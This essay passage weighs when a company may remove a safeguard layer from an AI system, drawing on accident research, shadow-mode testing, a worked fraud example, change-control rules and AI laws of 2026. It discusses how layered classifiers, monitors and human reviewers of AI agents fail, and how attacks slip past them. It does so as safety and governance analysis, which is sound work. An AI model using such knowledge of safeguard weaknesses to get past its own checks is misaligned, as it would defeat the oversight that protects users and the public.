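The sociologist Charles Perrow argues more generally in *Normal Accidents* that adding safeguards can create new kinds of accident in systems whose parts affect each other quickly and in ways that nobody foresees, because the safeguards make those systems more complex. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

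*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) accepts much of Perrow's case against redundancy but argues that engineers can also make a system safer by eliminating a hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous chemical with a harmless one. Similarly, a company that takes away an agent's password to the customer database may no longer need several checks on what the agent does there. Eliminating the hazard is one of the best reasons to remove a layer, because the safety of the change doesn't depend on another safeguard catching the same attacks.

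Other critics think Sagan exaggerated. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much Sagan's result depends on the numbers he assumes. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each additional guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value, the force becomes much stronger than it ever does in Sagan's model and never collapses. Larger forces can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes it harder for an insider to help attackers.

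Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's three effects. Infiltration made security worse and shirking made the guards less efficient, but riskier behaviour did not reduce security by itself. The simulation relied mostly on Sagan's hypotheses, so it is weak evidence about real guards. Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009) conclude in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* that a backup's value depends on how often it fails for the same reason as the thing it backs up. A company therefore has to measure what a layer does in its own stack.

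### A test for removing a layer

The company should first write down the harm the layer addresses and everything the layer does about it, including jobs outside its official purpose. Uber overlooked such jobs when it judged the second employee in its test cars only by the recording work, which a tablet had made easier.

It also has to define what counts as a catch. In Yang's tests of safeguards for agents, a layer could refer an action to a human instead of blocking it. Yang added a layer of fixed rules to each of the four possible groups of three AI judges and counted the dangerous actions that only the new layer caught. In total, the rules added 31 catches if a referral counted as a catch, and 86 if it didn't. Adding a fourth judge instead added 21 or 22, depending on the definition. The rules therefore added about one and a half times as many catches as another judge by the first definition,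 and about four times as many by the second. A company that plans to cut its human reviewers should not count referrals to them as catches.

The next step is *shadow mode*, in which a system records what it would have done while something else makes the real decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for new controllers before they take over, but it also works for a layer that might be removed. The company keeps the layer running without letting it block anything, and counts the harmful attempts that only this layer would have stopped. This means letting some attacks through, which may be acceptable for spam but not for nerve agents. For severe harms, the layer should keep blocking while the company replays what it blocks through an isolated copy of the other layers.

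Shadow mode is better at finding false positives than at proving that a safeguard is unnecessary. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent that looked for suspicious repetition. On its first run, it wrongly flagged star ratings from about ten sources. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alert. That is good evidence that the fix worked but little evidence about the monitor's value, because there may have been nothing to catch.

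So the company also needs to attack its own system. The testers should know how the other layers work and write attacks meant to get past them, then check whether the layer in question stops any. Bunn recommends that people independent of the guards design mock attacks, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they might shirk. Neither the team that runs a layer nor the team that wants to remove it should design its test.

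Testers should also remove groups of layers together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards one at a time, then compared estimates based on those tests with measurements of assembled stacks. Wherever the data were good enough to tell, the estimates understated how many attacks got through. For one stack, the estimated refusal rate for harmless requests was 60 per cent, but the measured rate was 83 per cent. Four layers have only 16 possible combinations, but ten have 1,024, so a company with ten could test removing each of the 45 pairs, plus larger groups that share a model, a supplier or a budget.

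The test must also match what will happen after the removal. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied a gateway that checks agents' calls to outside tools. Its earlier stages sent 7,453 of 25,000 prompts to a classifier as borderline. Switching the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 of the gateway's decisions, depending on how the gateway then handled the prompts it would have sent there. When they instead forced the classifier to call every prompt harmless, the gateway could release at most 152 prompts, all of them attacks, because other rules blocked the rest. Much of the protection credited to the classifier came from the gateway's default of blocking anything unresolved. If a company tests a removal with that default but launches with one that allows unresolved prompts, the test result won't apply.

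The company should compare the proposed stack with the original one as well as the current one, testing all three with the same attacks and model. Old test results aren't enough, because the attacks and the model may have improved since. Without the comparison to the original, a series of small losses can pass every test, as in the four-layer example.

None of these steps measures deterrence, because outside attackers still believe the layer is there. The company can tell its testers that the layer is gone and see what they try, but it can't easily predict how many new attackers would turn up. It may be more practical to calculate how many it would take to reverse the decision.

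Before removing the layer, the company should write down what evidence would make it bring the layer back. Otherwise managers may treat a near miss as proof that the remaining safeguards work. The evidence might be a rise in attempts, a worse score on regular tests, a new model, or a change to another layer that the decision relied on. The company also has to keep the old layer in working order, since a classifier that nobody has retrained for a year is a poor fallback.

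Removal can then happen in stages. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a process for changing the policies that control agents. Engineers copy the current policy, edit the copy, and test it on clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of real traffic. An independent person also reviews it. The edited policy runs in shadow mode, then on a limited share of traffic, before it fully takes effect. Anthropic carried out part of a removal test when it compared Claude Code's approval prompts with a classifier.

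### A worked example

Suppose a company originally protected its chatbot against use for fraud with an input classifier, an output classifier, human reviewers who cost $600,000 a year, and a phone check for new accounts that costs $100,000. It dropped the phone check last year and now proposes to drop the reviewers. It faces 10,000 fraud attempts a year, and each successful one costs the victims $5,000. The company runs 2,000 test attacks against each version of the stack. The total in the table adds the victims' losses to the cost of the reviewers and the phone check.

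| Stack | Test attacks that got through | Frauds a year | Victims' losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with all four layers | 10 | 50 | $250,000 | $950,000 |
| Current, without the phone check | 20 | 100 | $500,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Both classifiers only | 26 | 130 | $650,000 | $650,000 |
| Both classifiers and the phone check | 13 | 65 | $325,000 | $425,000 |
| Input classifier only | 240 | 1,200 | $6,000,000 | $6,000,000 |

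Compared with the current stack, dropping the reviewers saves $600,000 and costs victims $150,000, so the removal looks justified. But comparison with the original stack shows that dropping the phone check was a mistake, because it saved $100,000 and cost victims $250,000. The best choice is to drop the reviewers and bring back the phone check. The last row shows that the reviewers can be dropped only if the output classifier stays.

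Removing the reviewers might weaken deterrence, but with the phone check restored, attempts would have to rise to about 26,000 a year before the original stack became the better choice. The company might decide in advance to bring the reviewers back if attempts reach 20,000 a year, or before anyone loosens the output classifier.

These figures are imprecise because dropping the reviewers from the current stack let through only six more test attacks. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 65 frauds a year. Even 65 a year would not justify the cost of the reviewers, but this assumes that the test attacks resemble real ones.

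### What the test can't show about rare catastrophes

Now suppose that the layer guards against biological weapons and removing it lets through none of 2,000 additional test attacks. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of extra successes could still be as high as 0.15 per cent. At 20 serious attempts a year, that would allow about one extra success every 33 years, which few people would accept. The calculation also assumes that the testers thought of the kinds of attack that matter.

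Downer describes what can happen when tests leave out a condition that matters. In 1982 all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean. The industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as a faulty instrument. Volcanic ash had clogged the engines, a problem that no number of tests in clean air would have revealed, and they restarted only after the plane had descended out of the ash cloud.

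For harms on this scale, the company should remove a layer only if testing finds no problem with removing it and the company can explain either why the hazard has gone or why another layer stops the same attacks by a different method. This rule will keep some useless layers in place. That is acceptable when they are cheap, but an expensive layer could use money that would do more good elsewhere, so the rule can't be absolute.

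### Rules in other industries

The US process safety standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued in 1992, requires change control at plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Before changing equipment or procedures, a plant must consider the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. Replacing a part with an equivalent one is exempt. The duration requirement is especially useful because someone has to set an end date for a temporary bypass.

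AI developers would have to decide what counts as an equivalent part. A newer version of a classifier usually isn't equivalent, and a company may not know the version has changed. Yang requested a particular model as one of his judges, but the service supplied a different version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the change showed up only in a log of which model had answered each call. Change control for AI therefore has to record which version actually ran.

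The record of such rules is mixed. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 people in or near trailers that BP had placed close to a hazardous unit. BP had begun reviewing their placement, but people moved into the trailers before the review was finished. Reviews can also become routine. Dulac and colleagues note that the Space Shuttle had over 3,000 waivers in force at any time, for a little over 4,000 critical components. It is hard to estimate how many accidents change control has prevented, because nobody can observe what a rejected change would have caused.

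*Layer-of-protection analysis* tests whether the safeguards that remain are enough. Suppose pressure builds up dangerously once in ten years. An operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and an automatic shutdown fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, an accident should happen about once in 10,000 years. Without the shutdown, it would happen about once in 100 years. The analyst compares this rate with a limit set beforehand.

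A safeguard counts in this analysis only if it can prevent the accident by itself, people can audit it, and it is independent of the cause and the other safeguards. By that standard, two classifiers built from the same model would probably count as one. Layers can also fail together when they share staff. Downer mentions a Lockheed plane on which the same maintenance staff left the seals out of the oil lines of all three engines.

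The method's main weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as independent. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, American and European regulators had identically worded rules about separating backup wiring, but the Europeans read theirs more strictly and made Boeing redesign the wiring. An AI developer that judges whether its own layers are independent has an incentive to choose the looser reading.

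A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument relies on a safeguard, a company can't remove that safeguard without making the argument again. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, and operators must get the regulator to accept material changes.

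A safety case depends on the quality of the reasoning behind it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with 30 years of successful flying was safe. They treated the safety case as paperwork to support a conclusion they had already reached.

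### The law on AI as of December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that large developers of the most capable models must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

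Whether SB 53 covers the removal of a single safeguard depends on how the developer wrote its framework. If the developer promised to use a biology classifier, switching it off without changing the framework would probably break the law. If the developer promised only "appropriate safeguards", it may be able to remove the classifier without telling anyone. A developer must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). But removing a classifier may not count as modifying the model, because the two are usually separate. The framework also concerns only catastrophic risks, so the law would hardly affect a fraud filter.

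The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, the National Law Review reports. The strictest duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, so one fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for them. The law's protection for employees may matter more, because the staff it covers are among the most likely to know that a layer has been removed. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that staff who handle critical safety incidents can report violations or substantial dangers to the authorities, and the company can't retaliate. ZwillGen notes that the state's first annual summaries of incidents and employee reports are due from January 2027.

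The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering individual safeguards. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each of their most capable models, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the safeguards and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to think the explanation no longer holds. Removing a classifier that the explanation relied on should trigger an update even if the company's framework stays the same. However, a developer that considers the classifier redundant may conclude that its explanation still holds, and it makes that judgment before the regulator hears about the removal. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

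New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended, closely follows California's law. It too applies to an individual safeguard mainly through what the developer has promised in its framework. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so New York has not yet enforced it. California and the EU also seem to have no public case of penalising a developer for removing a safeguard.

### Who should decide

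In the fraud example, the company saves the reviewers' salaries while strangers bear the losses. A product team that counted only its own costs would remove all four layers. But the product team knows best how much trouble a layer causes its customers, and is often the first to notice that a check has become pointless. So it should be able to propose any removal, and to decide alone when the possible harm is minor and easy to reverse.

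For anything more serious, a separate safety team should run the test and be able to refuse the removal. It can look at the whole stack, whereas each product team sees only its own part. It needs its own budget and direct access to the board, because a safety team can otherwise end up depending on the organization it is supposed to check, as NASA's did. The team will also be biased toward keeping layers, because people will blame it for an accident but rarely for an unnecessary safeguard. To counter this, the company could require it to nominate a few layers for possible removal each year.

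The board should set the limits on risk, because how much danger to accept in return for a useful product is a moral and political question as well as a technical one. Dulac and colleagues argue that engineers can inform these decisions but can't settle them. A board can't review every threshold, but it can use the original set of safeguards as a baseline and require its own approval before the total risk rises above a set amount. This would catch a series of small removals that no single team had reason to question.

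The board still represents the company, so removals that affect catastrophic risks also need outside review. Independent reviewers such as METR can repeat the tests and challenge the company's assumptions, as long as the company can't choose which results they see or veto their conclusions. Regulators have the authority to insist on that access, but they would struggle to approve every change to software that companies update weekly. They could instead require companies to notify them before removing a layer that the safety argument relies on, early enough for them to object.

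Restoring a layer in an emergency should take much less approval than removing it. An engineer who sees attacks getting through should be able to switch a classifier back on at once and explain afterwards. Each emergency restoration should expire after a few weeks unless the safety team tests the layer and decides to keep it, so that unneeded layers don't accumulate.
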